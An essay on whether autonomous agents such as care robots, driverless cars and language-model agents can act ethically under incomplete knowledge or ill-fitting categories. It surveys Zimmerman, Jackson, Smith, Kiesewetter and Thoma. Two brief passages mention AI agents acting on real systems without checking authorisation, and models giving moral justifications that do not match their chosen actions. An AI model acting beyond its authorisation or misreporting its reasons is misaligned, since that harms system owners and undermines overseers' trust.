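# How limited knowledge and interpretive frameworks affect whether autonomous agents can act ethically

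## What it means for an agent to know, interpret and act ethically

An autonomous agent is a person or machine that chooses its actions without step-by-step instruction. Its picture of its situation is always incomplete. Philosophers have long argued over what a person with false or partial information ought to do. Engineers now face a related problem, because driverless cars, care robots and software agents act on descriptions of the world that nobody has checked. Many software agents run on large language models, which learn from text to predict and produce language. Philosophers and engineers both face the question of whether an agent can act ethically when its knowledge has gaps or its categories do not fit the case.

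In a hypothetical case, a care robot on its night round in a nursing home finds a woman sitting motionless in an armchair with her eyes closed. She has fainted, but the robot classifies her as asleep, dims the lamp and moves on.

Several faults could cause this. The robot may hold a false belief because a broken sensor reports a normal pulse, even though it can tell sleep from fainting. It may have no belief at all about a relevant fact, such as the double dose of a sedative she took at nine, because nobody entered it in her record. Or it may be uncertain, with a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.9 that she is asleep and 0.1 that she is unconscious. Whether it should then wake her depends on how bad each mistake would be, which decision theory can quantify.

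A missing category is harder to detect. Suppose the software offers only "awake", "asleep" and "absent", and the patient's state is none of these. Even if every sensor works perfectly, the robot will divide its credence among the three labels and give nearly all of it to "asleep" as the nearest fit. More readings of the same kind will increase its confidence in "asleep". A better sensor or a question to the nurse would repair a false belief, a gap or a doubt, but here the robot cannot record the right answer until somebody adds a label for it.

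The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), describes a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year. It sorts dates correctly until the end of 1999, but after that it treats 2003 as earlier than 1998. The stored digits are accurate and the program has not changed, but it now has to compare years from different centuries, which two digits cannot distinguish.

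### Representations, frameworks and biases

A representation is the internal description of a situation from which an agent chooses its action. An interpretive framework is the set of categories and background assumptions the agent uses to decide what its evidence means and which facts matter. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) connect the two by describing a representation as both a surrogate inside the reasoner for things outside it and an answer to the question "In what terms should I think about the world?" They compare it to strong glasses, which sharpen one part of the view and blur the rest.

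Davis and colleagues compare two early programs for medical diagnosis. MYCIN uses rules that link symptoms to diseases, while INTERNIST matches the patient against typical cases of each disease, which it files by organ system. The two programs therefore have different tasks even when the patient is the same. Someone also had to decide which conditions to list as diseases before either program could diagnose a patient. That decision has moral weight, and Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as entries that doctors have disputed.

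Likewise, a security robot in the nursing home with the same video of the armchair would correctly record "no intruder".

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) sets out a theoretical model of how a machine could get from raw data to such a description. A perception module takes in images and sensor readings, uses stored knowledge to work out the context and pick out what is relevant, and checks the result for consistency before updating the machine's picture of the world. A driverless car built this way would raise a warning or discard the data if it found an inconsistency. This check is a sensible guard against bad sensors, but if the stored knowledge is wrong, it could also discard the reading that would have exposed the error.

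A cognitive bias is a different kind of fault, a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm such as consistency or accuracy. If the care robot gives "asleep" a credence of 0.95 in cases where only eight residents in ten are asleep, it is biased when judged by accuracy, though a single wrong guess would not show bias. The norm has to be stated because engineers might deliberately tune the robot to call the nurse too often, and they might be right to, given the harm a missed emergency could do.

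Davis and colleagues argue that every description of the natural world leaves something out, because only the thing itself matches the thing in every respect. Even flawless logic produces false conclusions when applied to a faulty description. They write of any entity that reasons about the natural world that "if it reasons long enough and broadly enough, it is guaranteed to err". They add that some errors matter more than others, and that a well-chosen representation can minimise or even eliminate error for a specific task. Since no agent could meet an ethical standard that required a perfect representation, a more useful standard is that an agent's representation should include what matters most for its task.

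### Three standards of ethical action

"Acting ethically" is ambiguous too. It can mean doing what is right given the actual facts (correctness) or what is reasonable given the agent's evidence (justification). The woman needed help, so leaving her was incorrect whatever the sensors showed, but it was justified if all the evidence suggested she was asleep, unless someone is to blame for the evidence being so limited. Philosophers disagree about which standard determines whether an act is morally wrong. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, describes subjectivists, who ground wrongness in the agent's beliefs or evidence, and objectivists, who ground it in the actual circumstances.

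Under the standard of reasons, whether an agent acts ethically depends on why it acts. Suppose the robot does call the nurse, but only because the armchair blocks its vacuum cleaner's route. Help arrives in time, but the robot's success looks like luck. Nomy Arpaly, whom Fearnley quotes, holds that an agent deserves praise for a right act when it acted for "the reasons making it right", and Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) contrasts this with a rival account, on which the agent must act because the act is morally right. The difference is large for a machine, since Arpaly's view requires it to respond to the woman's danger, while the rival view seems to require some grasp of rightness as such.

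Different kinds of evidence bear on different standards.

| Evidence | What it records | Standard it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Crash investigations of driverless cars | The real scene, and often the car's own classification of it | Correctness; justification where the logs survive |
| Incidents in which AI agents took real systems for part of a test | The signs available to the agent, its actions, its written reasoning | Correctness and justification; reasons only weakly |
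| Experiments that compare language models with people | Judgements on written cases | Consistency and agreement with people; correctness only where the answer is not in dispute |
| Experiments with unwelcome evidence | Whether judgement shifts with the conclusion when the evidence is equally good | Justification |
| Tests of self-correction | Whether an agent finds and repairs its own mistake | Correctness of the repair; justification if the signs of error were there to see |

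Philosophical and formal arguments test no agent. They bear on what the standards demand and whether any agent could meet them.

An agent's reasons are hard to assess. Moor thought the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence would be to ask it to justify its decisions, since people disagree so much about which decisions are right. Language models have made that test look less reliable. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that nearly all of 13 models used the moral vocabulary of the highest stages on a scale of human moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. It also reports that some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

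One can instead test an agent's ethical competence by changing details of a case and checking whether its answer changes appropriately. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind on a plan for such tests, explained the idea to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news outlet. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine for a surprise party. A competent agent should therefore change its answer if the deception is for a surprise party, but not if the day changes from Monday to Tuesday. May does not believe that current systems have this competence, though he thinks future ones might.

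Even in a test of that kind, the agent works from a description that somebody else has written. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, measured how much this helps. They collected answers to moral cases from six language models and from lay people, and asked several hundred other people to compare the answers in pairs. On 12 published cases, four of the six models beat the lay answers at picking out the morally relevant features, and none did worse. On 12 new cases, with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones, three models did worse than the lay answers and none did better. In the published cases, the writers had already sorted the facts by removing irrelevant details and using words like "steal".

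The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date. It also favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, however, so it does not easily explain the reversal.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic. They split moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Free-form answers from three leading models scored 68–72% against those lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write such lists themselves, coverage rose to 84–89%.

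That is good evidence that the models have the moral knowledge, but weaker evidence that they can select from it. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, reached 86% on the same exercise, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, but the score could also be high because a long enough list includes nearly all of them. Zhu and Lazar agree that writing a list and organising an answer are separate tasks.

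### Moor's four types, and whether machines have obligations

Moor sorted ethical machines into four types by what they can do. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like cash machines and the alarms that warn pilots they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can also do this, and they have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Wandmacher (2016), in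 *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the lesser types are not agents.

The care robot with three labels is an implicit agent at best. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, and he did not consider their lack of consciousness or free will a decisive objection. A chess program has neither and still plays good chess, provided it receives adequate information and processes it well. He thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was probably that robots lack common-sense knowledge.

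Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that present machines have no obligations because nothing can make them better or worse off, they bear no moral responsibility, and they cannot respond to duties. Sifakis likewise denies that current AI systems act intentionally or are accountable for what they do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to identify and evaluate what is morally relevant, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. A machine might have some moral competence without being a moral agent.

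Judith Jarvis Thomson used "ought" in a thinner sense when she held that a toaster ought to toast bread, because one that did not would be defective. Francis and Karhu reply that in this sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire on any properly authorised order, even at an innocent civilian, so the word no longer tracks morality. Moor's approach keeps more of the ordinary meaning. He borrows Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a complex system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals. We can then ask whether a robot decided well given its beliefs, and repair it if it did not.

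Investigators seem able to judge correctness (whether a car should have braked) and justification (whether its data supported its reading of the road) without deciding whether the car owed anyone anything. The dispute over such obligations does matter for the standard of reasons.

Francis and Karhu prefer to frame the moral question as how people ought to program the machine. They reject the obvious answer, that it should do whatever a person on the spot ought to do, partly because the programmer usually knows less. In their example, three unconscious patients have a disease that will take one of three equally likely forms, each of which spares a different patient and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, saving the two who would have died and killing the one who would have lived. A doctor who gives the drug knowing the form would be killing an identifiable patient, which most people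 think is wrong. Someone who programs a robot in advance to give the drug cuts every patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, which seems permissible.

A critic can answer that the programmer already knows that, whichever form appears, the robot will do what the doctor must not. Francis and Karhu respond that common-sense morality does not consistently follow the principle behind this objection. For example, we let lorries deliver aspirin for headaches, although the extra traffic is bound to kill somebody.

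### The assumption of perfect information

Public debate about machine ethics mostly ignores such gaps in knowledge. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey from MIT that has gathered over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should hit. Each question offers two certain outcomes. Mihály Héder argues that such puzzles assume perfect information, which neither the designers nor the car will ever have. The puzzles describe a choice made at the scene, but designers work long before then and cannot foresee which situations will arise or how their system will represent them. He calls this the design-time knowledge gap.

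Part of the gap comes from the surroundings. Braking distance depends on the road surface, and a pedestrian may jump into the path the car has just chosen. Héder is more interested in the part that comes from the machine itself. Processors slow down when they get hot, so the same car may recognise the same scene better on a cool day. Pedestrians may see a pale grey car later than a bright yellow one and so be hit by it more often, though nothing in the design documents distinguishes the two. The car attaches probabilities to what it detects, but it learned them from past driving, which over-represents the places and people that adopted the technology early. Héder concludes that any representation of a situation is only one hypothesis among alternatives, and that engineers should learn how a system behaves by testing it with people.

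Héder makes a strong argument against writing fixed verdicts into a car, but he does not show how often the gap changes an outcome, because the grey car is a thought experiment and he gives no rates. He also assumes that without a driver, every moral decision has to be made at design time. That fits a system with fixed responses better than one that weighs considerations as it acts, as Moor's explicit agents would. Such a system makes part of the decision at the scene, but it can weigh only what its representation contains. If a care robot with three labels classified a woman as sleeping, it would deliberate on that basis, however carefully it did so.

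## What philosophers say an agent ought to do when it lacks the facts

Philosophers mostly use examples about doctors when they discuss what an agent ought to do if its information is wrong or incomplete. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman distinguishes three answers. On the objective view, an agent ought to choose the option that is in fact best. On the subjective view, it ought to choose the option it believes is best. On the prospective view, what it ought to do depends on its evidence, and in the first rough version of this view, it ought to choose the option that is probably best. Zimmerman leaves "best" open, so a utilitarian can define it in terms of happiness and a rights theorist in terms of respect for rights.

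The three views can disagree about how to treat a single patient. Suppose a doctor can treat a rash with an ointment, a tablet or an injection. The ointment would in fact work best, but she believes the tablet would, and her evidence, which she has not weighed properly, favours the injection. The objective view requires the ointment, the subjective view the tablet and the prospective view the injection. Zimmerman, who gives a case like this, thinks it would be no help to tell her that she ought to give each drug in a different sense of "ought", because she can give only one. He concludes that a conscientious person who asks what to do has a single sense of "ought" in mind, and that the three views are rival accounts of it.

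Kiesewetter (2011) points out in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* that, on the subjective view, an agent could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, even with overwhelming evidence for it. For example, a nurse who talked herself out of believing an alarm would have no duty to answer it. Because of this problem, much of the recent argument has been between the objective view and views based on evidence.

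### Jackson's drug case

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published an example that has shaped this debate. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill John, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

Let a complete cure count as 100, a partial cure as 90, death as −1,000 and no treatment as 0. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

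EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × value(outcome)

Drug A scores 90. Drugs B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. With these values, giving B or C would score higher than giving A only if Jill were more than 99% sure that it was the cure.

Yet Jill knows for certain that drug A is not the best option, because either B or C would cure John completely. B and C each have an even chance of being best, so choosing the option most likely to be best would mean gambling with his life. The rough form of the prospective view therefore fails, and Zimmerman replaces it with the requirement, at least to a first approximation, to choose the option with the greatest expected value.

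He also uses the case to argue against the objective view. He says that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious doctor would give drug A, but she would know that this was wrong if the objective view were true. He concludes that the objective view is false.

The calculation can cover doubts about values as well as facts. A review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates this with a different choice for Jill. She can make one complete cure only by killing a dog, and another only by destroying the last members of an unremarkable species of lichen. A guru she trusts tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance, but will not say which. She knows what each act would destroy, but not how much its loss would matter. A conscientious doctor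 would choose a milder treatment that harms nothing. Zimmerman gets this result by weighting each value an outcome might have by how strongly the agent's evidence supports it.

Objectivists often reply by distinguishing what Jill ought to do from what we could blame her for. They agree that giving B or C would be reckless, but deny that she therefore ought to give A. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves Jill without guidance. Worse, if she accepted the objective view, she would believe she ought not to give A. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do, so Jill would be under pressure to take a 50% risk of killing John.

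The Notre Dame review suggests a better reply. A conscientious person usually avoids what she knows to be wrong because she can usually identify something permissible. When she cannot, she may knowingly commit a small wrong to avoid risking a much worse one. This gives Jill the guidance Kiesewetter asks for. But weighing the chances of small and great wrongs looks much like the calculation above, so the two sides may disagree mainly about which result to call an obligation.

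Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, criticizes Zimmerman's premise about conscientious people. Suppose Jill has reason to be 99.998% sure that the objective view is true. She then believes that giving drug A is almost certainly wrong, but she should clearly still give it. Under Zimmerman's premise, she may take that risk, but she may not give the drug if she is fully convinced that doing so is wrong. Smith sees no good reason to treat the two cases so differently.

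She then turns his argument against his own view. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two drugs, and any option might lead to a cure. If he does nothing, the worst result is that the tremor continues and the patient loses the use of a foot, which Smith scores at −30. With the drugs, the patient could lose the use of a hand, and the worst results score −110 and −160. Harry has no idea of the probabilities, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the greatest expected value. A conscientious Harry would still do nothing. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the prospective view is therefore false too, and Harry ought to follow the minimax rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Somebody could then construct a case against minimax, so Smith concludes that the argument cannot establish any account of obligation.

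Zimmerman accepted Harry's case as a problem and revised his view. On the revised view, what an agent ought to do depends on the justified credences she has actually formed, not on evidence she has yet to think through. According to the Notre Dame review, this change has drawbacks. If an agent thinks for another minute and changes her mind, we would normally say that she has discovered what she ought to do. The revised view implies instead that her first answer was correct and her obligation then changed. The review also describes a Nazi doctor who honestly believes that his prisoners' suffering counts for nothing. If he has formed no justified belief to the contrary, the revised view implies that they have no right against him. A version that counts all the agent's evidence can avoid this implication if evidence available to everyone shows that suffering matters.

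### Advice from someone better informed

Views on which what an agent ought to do depends on her evidence have trouble explaining advice. Suppose Jill asks a colleague, who knows that drug C is the cure and tells her, "You ought to give C." This seems true and exactly what she wanted to know. But on these views, the evidence she had when she asked means she ought to give A, so the advice appears to be false.

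Kiesewetter objects to the view that the colleague means "ought" relative to his evidence while Jill means it relative to hers, because they would then be talking past each other. After hearing the advice, Jill would naturally say she had been wrong to think she ought to give A, which makes sense only if she and her colleague were answering the same question.

His own solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she has to act. By then her colleague will have told her about drug C, so the colleague's advice is true. If he is out of earshot, she ought to give drug A. If she hears him but distrusts him, what she ought to do depends on whether her distrust is justified.

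Zimmerman proposed a different solution in his 2014 book, where he takes Jill's question about what she ought to do to mean what she would be obliged to do later if she and her colleague both did what they ought to do in the meantime. Kiesewetter (2018) replies in *What kind of perspectivism?* with a case he calls "Jackass", in which the colleague knows which drug is the cure but refuses to say. If he had done what he ought, Jill would now be obliged to give B or C, so on Zimmerman's reading she knows that A is the wrong answer to her question. A conscientious doctor would still give A. The argument Zimmerman used against the objective view therefore also defeats his own solution.

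In the 2018 paper, Kiesewetter also refines his own account. What an agent ought to do at a later time depends on the evidence she would have by then if she had done everything she had decisive reason to do in the meantime. If Jill has until tomorrow to decide and ought to phone a specialist today, facts that the call would reveal can already bear on what she ought to do tomorrow. Similarly, a care robot's present sensor readings alone could not justify its choice if it had time to call the nurse.

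The Notre Dame review presents a case against Zimmerman's view in which an adviser knows that one option will be disastrous and perversely recommends it. If the listener has good reason to trust him, her evidence now favours the disastrous option, so on Zimmerman's view his advice is, strangely, true. Kiesewetter's view seems open to the same objection, since he accepts that advice can make itself true. The objective view avoids the problem, because an adviser's words cannot change which drug is the cure.

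### Principles that an agent can use

Smith developed her own theory in a 2018 book, which Peter Graham reviewed the following year. In the book, she considers whether a moral theory has to be usable to be true. One reason to think so is fairness. If some people could not use the true theory, they would be unable to live a successful moral life through no fault of their own.

As Graham (2019), in his review of *Making Morality Work*, explains, Smith treats error differently from ignorance and uncertainty. The difference comes from her definition of a usable principle. In what she calls the core sense, an agent can directly use a principle to decide what to do if and only if:

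- there is some feature such that the principle prescribes actions because they have it;
- the agent believes that there is some act she could perform;
- the agent believes that this act would have the feature;
- if she believed that the principle prescribes actions with that feature, and wanted all things considered to derive a prescription from it, she would derive a prescription for this act because she believes it has the feature.

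An agent can use a principle even if her beliefs about her options are false. Suppose the principle is that a doctor should give whichever drug is best for the patient. A doctor who is wrongly convinced that drug B is the cure can use this principle, and she will kill her patient by doing so. Jill cannot use it, because she knows that she doesn't know which drug is best, and so has no belief of the form "this drug is the best one". Smith also defines an extended sense of usability, in which the agent's beliefs about her options must be true. No plausible theory is usable by everyone in that sense, since anyone can be mistaken.

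Smith therefore leaves moral principles unchanged in cases of error and relies on excuses to protect people who make honest mistakes. Extra rules would not help much, because people can rarely tell which rules would correct for their errors.

Smith adds a ranked series of decision guides for agents who are ignorant or uncertain. The highest guide repeats the principle. The next permits only options that maximise expected value, measured by the principle's own standard of right and wrong. Lower guides require less information, and the lowest permits anything the agent can do. An agent should follow the highest guide it can use. Jill cannot use the principle, but she can compare expected values, so she gives drug A. Harry has no probabilities, so he must use a lower guide. If the series includes minimax, he can use that and leave the tremor untreated. Smith does not claim to have worked out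 the full series.

Smith's approach suits an agent that knows which facts it lacks. A robot that is sure the woman in the armchair is asleep has all the beliefs it needs to use the highest guide, so it never moves down to a more cautious one. If its software has no label for fainting, it cannot even include the possibility that she has fainted in an expected-value calculation. Smith treats this as an excusable error but does not offer a way to correct it.

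The guides work better when the robot has the label "unconscious" but is unsure whether it applies. With a credence of 0.9 that the resident is asleep and 0.1 that she is unconscious, the robot should wake her if leaving an unconscious resident alone is more than nine times as bad as waking a sleeping one.

The first of Graham's two objections is that an agent may be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith responds by adding precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, "counsels" for ranking the maxims, and so on without end. The agent gets guidance at the level where her uncertainty stops. Graham asks what happens if it never stops. Smith concedes that her theory would then give no guidance, but she expects such agents to be rare. Graham suspects they are common, because each level is more abstract than the one below and people tend to be less sure about abstract questions.

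Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, quotes Smith's remark that she has "difficulty seeing how [the theory] could be improved" to avoid such cases. He notes that moral sceptics, who are unsure at every level, still deliberate and act much like other people. In his view, this is because deciding what to do differs from believing that one ought to do it, and no amount of moral knowledge can settle the decision. If he is right, radical uncertainty need not stop anyone from acting. But his point would not help an uncertain agent work out which choice is better, which was the purpose of Smith's guides.

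Graham's second objection is that an agent can use a principle without full belief. Suppose pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more happiness than doing nothing and a 50% chance of making no difference. Someone who accepts that she ought to maximise happiness will press it, and she has surely used the principle to decide. Smith's definition implies that this person has not used it, because she does not believe pressing the button will produce more happiness. Smith accepts such results. In her own example, an employee who is only fairly confident that opening a safe is part of her job cannot use a principle requiring her to do her job.

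Graham is right that this is too strict. He hopes a better definition would make the decision guides unnecessary, so that uncertain agents, like mistaken ones, would need only the original principle and suitable excuses. The button example does not show that they would. Pressing the button can only help or make no difference, so the principle supports pressing it however likely each outcome is. Drug B might cure John or kill him, and Jill cannot tell from "do what is best" alone how large a risk of death a better cure would justify. She needs some rule for weighing that risk against the benefit, whether or not we call it a decision guide.

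### When ignorance excuses

Smith and Graham both rely on excuses, so it matters when ignorance provides one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems we cannot blame him directly, because he knew he was pressing a button but was not aware of his act under an appropriate description, such as "starting the treadmill with Mary on it".

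Many philosophers also require the agent to have some awareness of the act's moral significance and likely consequences, and some require a belief that an alternative was available. The agent does not seem to need knowledge in the strict sense. In an example from Gideon Rosen, a man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He has no good reason to believe that the powder is poison, but we blame him just as much as if he had known.

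If a night nurse had made the care robot's mistake, she would have known that she was dimming the lamp for a resident, but not that she was leaving an unconscious woman without help. The second description shows what was wrong with her act. But her ignorance might be her own fault. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that is the agent's fault, does not fully excuse the act, so we need to know what makes ignorance culpable.

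Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy give a demanding answer, known as volitionism. We cannot choose our beliefs directly, so we are to blame for our ignorance only if we are to blame for an earlier act that caused it, which Smith calls a "benighting act". John, for example, might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. But if he did not realise that this was wrong, he acted from ignorance then too, and we have to look for an even earlier fault. The search can end only at an act he performed while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.

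Such acts may be rare. Rosen adds that we can seldom tell whether one has occurred, since it is hard to know other people's minds or even our own. If volitionism is true, most everyday blame for mistakes is unwarranted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who starts take-off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still. Volitionists would blame her only if they could trace her ignorance to an earlier act she knew was wrong.

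Volitionists extend the excuse to moral ignorance. On their view, a man raised to think that he may hurt women who threaten his honour is blameless unless he knowingly refused to question that belief. This matters for agents with a faulty interpretive framework, because such a man may be right about every non-moral fact.

Philosophers who find these results implausible have tried to stop the regress in several ways. A modest one is to require less awareness for blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who realises that an act might well be wrong can be to blame for doing it, even without believing that it is wrong. Others, such as William FitzPatrick, say that ignorance is culpable when it comes from vices like arrogance or laziness, whether or not the person recognises them as vices.

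Capacity-based views go further, holding that an agent can be to blame for an act she did not know she was performing, if she should have known and could have. In an example from George Sher, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there takes several hours, and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She never knowingly did wrong, and nothing suggests that she does not care about the dog. Many people still think she is to blame, and the capacity view explains why. She was able to remember, and nothing serious prevented her. A 2019 study by Murray and colleagues, cited in the Stanford entry, suggests that ordinary people judge such cases mainly by whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. Critics reply that remembering is something that happens to us, and that it is unfair to blame people for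 what they do not control.

Other philosophers base blame on a lack of moral concern. They argue that a slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for that person's interests, whatever he believes about the morality of slavery, so his moral ignorance does not excuse him. Most of them accept factual ignorance as an excuse, because someone who doesn't know he is hurting anyone usually isn't showing contempt. FitzPatrick and Levy object that blame should depend on whether we could reasonably have expected the person to do better.

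An inquiry into the care robot would look for different evidence under each view. Suppose an engineer left out a label for unconscious residents. A volitionist would look for a moment when he consciously took a shortcut he believed he should not take. A philosopher who stresses moral concern would ask whether he was indifferent to the residents' safety. A capacity theorist would ask whether a competent engineer with his information and time would have thought that residents might faint. This last question is the easiest to answer from design documents and test records, which makes the capacity view practical for investigators but does not show that it is true.

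### The duty to find out

Rosen calls duties to take steps to inform oneself before acting "procedural epistemic obligations". Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should check that nobody is behind the car before reversing. The driver's duty to look derives from the duty not to run people over. Such duties would also apply to AI agents that acted on other people's systems without checking their authorisation, if those agents can have duties.

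It is harder to say how much checking is enough. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that deontological theories that base duties on the agent's beliefs cannot correctly determine whether an agent ought to gather more information before acting. (Deontological theories judge acts at least partly by something other than their consequences.) Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, replies that such belief-based theories can, by using a method from decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information.

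Jackson's case illustrates this calculation. If Jill could run a perfect test to find out which drug is the cure, she would expect a result of 100 instead of the 90 she expects from drug A. The test is therefore worth running if its expense and any harm from delay total less than 10. If the test is right only 95% of the time, giving the drug it picks has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45. Jill should then give drug A whatever the result, so the test is worthless to her, even though it would greatly improve her knowledge. By this measure, an agent should seek information when it could improve the agent's decision by more than the expense and harm of getting it.

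Like the decision guides, the method only counts possibilities that the agent has already thought of. A robot that gave no credence to fainting would see no reason to call the nurse to check for it.

### Whose attitude to risk

In Jackson's case, the safe drug also has the greatest expected value. But the safer option often has the lower expected value, and the choice then depends on how much risk the agent should accept. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whose attitude to risk an artificial agent should apply. She assumes that such agents are not morally responsible and act as proxies for people. They could be proxies for the individuals who would otherwise have made each decision, such as drivers, or for those who control many decisions at once, such as designers and regulators.

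In Thoma's first example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, so the expected number saved is 1.5. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only expected value, would choose the gamble. It would do so even if the chance of saving three fell to 34%, because the expected number saved would still be 1.02. Thoma thinks many people would choose to save one person for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

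People who prefer a certain rescue to a gamble that would save more lives on average are averse to risk itself. Diminishing returns might explain why someone prefers a certain £100 to an even chance of £300, since the first £100 may be worth more to her than the next £200. They don't explain the preference for the certain rescue, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first. The standard approach to designing artificial agents rules out this aversion to risk because it has them maximise the expected value of their goals.

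A designer faces a different choice, because one rule will govern many rescues. Over 100 independent cases, always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain option therefore looks unreasonable for the designer.

Thoma gets a similar result for a driverless car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

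Thoma does not think either perspective is clearly right. If artificial agents act for individuals, they could come with adjustable risk settings, which would respect reasonable disagreement. When an individual's attitude to risk is unknown, they could apply the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. But more people would almost certainly die. If the agents act for designers or regulators, fewer people would die, but companies and governments would impose choices that people used to make for themselves. A car's owner might have to live with the memory of a gamble they would never have taken. Thoma also doubts that owners and designers can simply share responsibility, because each could end up answering for a choice that is reasonable only from the other's perspective.

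The argument for risk neutrality also depends on the probabilities being accurate and the cases being independent. Thoma stipulates both in her thought experiment, but real agents that run the same software will tend to share the same mistakes. Repetition evens out bad luck, but the losses from a shared mistake add up. If every rescue centre estimated the chance of saving three people at 50% when it was really 30%, always gambling would save about 90 people in 100 cases, fewer than the certain option would.

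## Formal arguments about categories, relevance and computing time

Smith's decision guides and the expected-value calculations both start from possibilities the agent already distinguishes. A short proof shows what an agent loses when it can't tell apart two situations that call for different acts.

### Two situations with one representation

Suppose an agent represents two situations, S and T, in exactly the same way. When it has that representation, the probability that it is in T is p, and the probability that it is in S is 1 − p. Suppose also that no act is permissible in both. The agent follows a policy, meaning a rule that selects an act from the representation alone, perhaps partly at random. Let x be the probability that it selects an act permissible in S, and y the probability that it selects one permissible in T. No act counts towards both, so x + y is at most 1. The agent then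 acts permissibly with probability

(1 − p)x + py

The chance of a permissible act cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, because the agent does best by always acting as the likelier situation requires. The chance of an impermissible act is therefore at least the smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p). If p is 0.3, every such policy errs at least 30% of the time. An agent that always acts as if it were in S errs exactly 30% of the time, so the minimum cannot be higher.

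The proof does not depend on the agent's intelligence or values, so even a morally exemplary agent with the same representation would face the same bound. The bound is closely related to the law of requisite variety, a principle from the theory of regulation.

The proof assumes that what is permissible can differ between two situations that the agent represents identically. The objective view allows this. The prospective view ties permissibility to the agent's evidence, so it also allows this when the evidence includes details that the representation omits. For example, the care robot's camera might record that a woman's lips are blue while its software reduces the image to "asleep". In such cases, the bound applies on the prospective view too.

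*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot with a deliberate gap of this kind. The robot serves three patients in separate rooms. It has information on its position, its battery level and who has called, but not on whether a caller wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. The designers don't let patients state how urgent a call is because they would be tempted to exaggerate. Coarse categories can therefore have benefits that the proof doesn't take into account.

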